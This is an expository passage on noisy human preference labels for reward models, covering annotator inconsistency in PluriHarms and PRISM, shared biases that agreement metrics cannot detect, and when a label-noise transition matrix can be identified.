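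### Inconsistent annotators and permissive ratings

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that less consistent annotators' ratings differ in a systematic direction from those of more consistent annotators. They analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

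Their measure of inconsistency is the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates every prompt in a theme 100 counts as perfectly consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones counts as less consistent. The lean may therefore partly reflect how finely people distinguish prompts. Random answers also pull an annotator's average towards the middle of the scale, which would look permissive if most prompts deserve ratings above 50. Without known correct ratings, we cannot tell from the 13-point difference which group is closer to the truth.

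Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix's simulations, which use five annotators per prompt, 17 verdicts changed with only consistent annotators and 11 with only inconsistent ones. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

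A person's judgments may also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit framework includes a method for investigating this, with five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on the effect. In their model, a reward model learns a preference averaged over the annotators' states. Suppose calm annotators prefer a soothing answer to a more useful one 40% of the time, and strained annotators 70% of the time. If half the labels come from strained annotators, the soothing answer wins 55% of comparisons.

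Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference comparisons. Preference datasets also rarely record workload, breaks or what annotators saw beforehand, so testing the hypothesis may require data that only the companies hold.

### Why agreement hides a shared bias

Developers often check quality by measuring how often annotators agree, but this cannot detect a bias that all the annotators share. In the earlier example, a concise answer was worth 1 more than a padded one, but a length bonus of 2 put the padded answer ahead by 1. Two annotators would agree 61% of the time with or without the bonus, because agreement depends on the size of the gap, not its direction.

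A stronger bias can make the data look better. With a length bonus of 4, the two annotators would agree 91% of the time. If the developer then discarded labels that disagreed with the majority, most of those discarded would favour the concise answer. As shown earlier, more labels of the same kind would not help either, so the developer needs evidence from outside the labels.

### Estimating the transition matrix

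With one label per pair, the data do not determine the transition matrix T. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that different combinations of T and the true probabilities can have the same product, and we can estimate only that product from the labels.

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which 70% of the observed labels are positive. The true label could always be positive, with a flip rate of 30%, or it could be positive 70% of the time, with flip rates of 10% for positive labels and 23.3% for negative ones (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7). Choosing between these explanations requires extra assumptions or data.

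**Confident examples.** The "perfect examples" of Patrini and colleagues are also called anchor points. *Dual T* (2020) describes estimating T from them as a widely used method. This method assumes that anchor points exist, that the developer can find them and estimate their label probabilities accurately, and that T is the same for all content.

These assumptions fit preference data poorly. No preference is completely certain under the Bradley–Terry model, which raises the estimate. But annotators probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so the estimate may be too low for close ones.

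Liu and colleagues prove that three independent noisy labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify T, the matrix of flip rates, when the true label is uncertain and the flip rates are unrestricted. The labels must share the same T, their errors must be independent given the true label, and each must carry some information about the true label. T can differ between examples. A flip rate of 80% can't be distinguished from one of 20% with the two labels exchanged, unless the rate is assumed to be below one half.

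Three labels per pair are needed because pairs of the same type have three unknowns: how often the first response is truly better, and the two flip rates. Across many such pairs, one label per pair gives one observed frequency. Two labels give two frequencies, the shares of pairs where both labels favour the first response and where both favour the second. Three labels give a third. If the two flip rates are equal, as they are after shuffling, there are only two unknowns and two labels are enough.

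The theorem assumes that all the labels refer to the same true label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator instead forms a preference independently. If 74% of labels favour one response in a pair, a thousand labels on that pair would measure the 74% precisely, but they would not show whether the true preference rate is 74% with no labels flipped or 90% with 20% of labels flipped.

Repeated answers from one person can separate the two if the person's preference stays fixed between sessions and they do not remember their first answer. Under those assumptions, the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* imply a flip rate of 20%.

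Many datasets have only one label per pair. Some methods that Liu and colleagues discuss therefore substitute the labels of similar examples for repeated labels, which assumes that neighbouring examples have the same true label. Others, like the learned flip model of Xu and colleagues, make T depend on chosen features.

The most direct method is to have experts relabel a random sample and count the disagreements. This assumes the experts are right. If they disagree with 20% of 200 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate runs from about 14% to 26%. That interval is too wide for a reliable correction, since overestimating the rate by even a few points badly exaggerates strong preferences. Narrowing it to ±2 points takes about 1,500 labels.

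Experts' preferences can vary too. The HH-RLHF researchers agreed with annotators 63% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of 37% if the researchers were always right. If each pair had a single correct answer and both groups erred independently and equally often, the same agreement would imply a flip rate of only about 24%. A major advantage of an expert sample is that it can expose a bias the annotators share, as long as the experts do not share it. Measuring a length bias, for instance, requires enough pairs where the better response is shorter and enough where it is longer.

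### Noise, or no preference at all?

A transition matrix assumes that a true label exists. One view is that richer noise models can handle whatever structure the errors have. A reward model could include separate parameters for each annotator and each item, which could capture one person's bias towards long answers or another's random clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available and that variable choices can express a real preference. Someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A that a model can reasonably learn.

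They reply that unstable answers have different causes and need different remedies. Some are non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but have to respond. Others are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where one person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart:

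| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Confusion about the task | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 |

One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude ratings like the first annotator's or give them less weight, and would redesign the question for ratings like the other annotator's.

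The 44 cases show that such answers exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected cases with large differences. They also estimate more broadly that 20% of similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) received inconsistent ratings. But only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical responses, so some of the rating differences may reflect real differences in quality. The classification also relies on judgment, and inattention could explain some of the ratings labelled as non-attitudes.

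Wu tested how firmly people hold their choices. After participants chose between two responses, the next page sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. They failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This fits the idea that people construct preferences as they go. But the swaps came after the choices, so they do not show that the original labels were wrong. Participants may also have forgotten the unfamiliar text.

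A noise model can represent random answers by giving them a flip rate of one half, which removes their influence. It can also represent the effect of wording if the data record the wording, but it provides no reason to treat one wording as the correct one. An annotator in PluriHarms rated the harm of one request for help in sabotaging a reactor's safety systems at 100 and that of an equivalent request in different technical terms at 0, so the average of 50 matches neither judgment.

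Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, at an extra cost of roughly 5% to 10%. This would identify annotators whose answers are close to random, but it would not detect one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "easy to act on", because that person's answers would be consistent.
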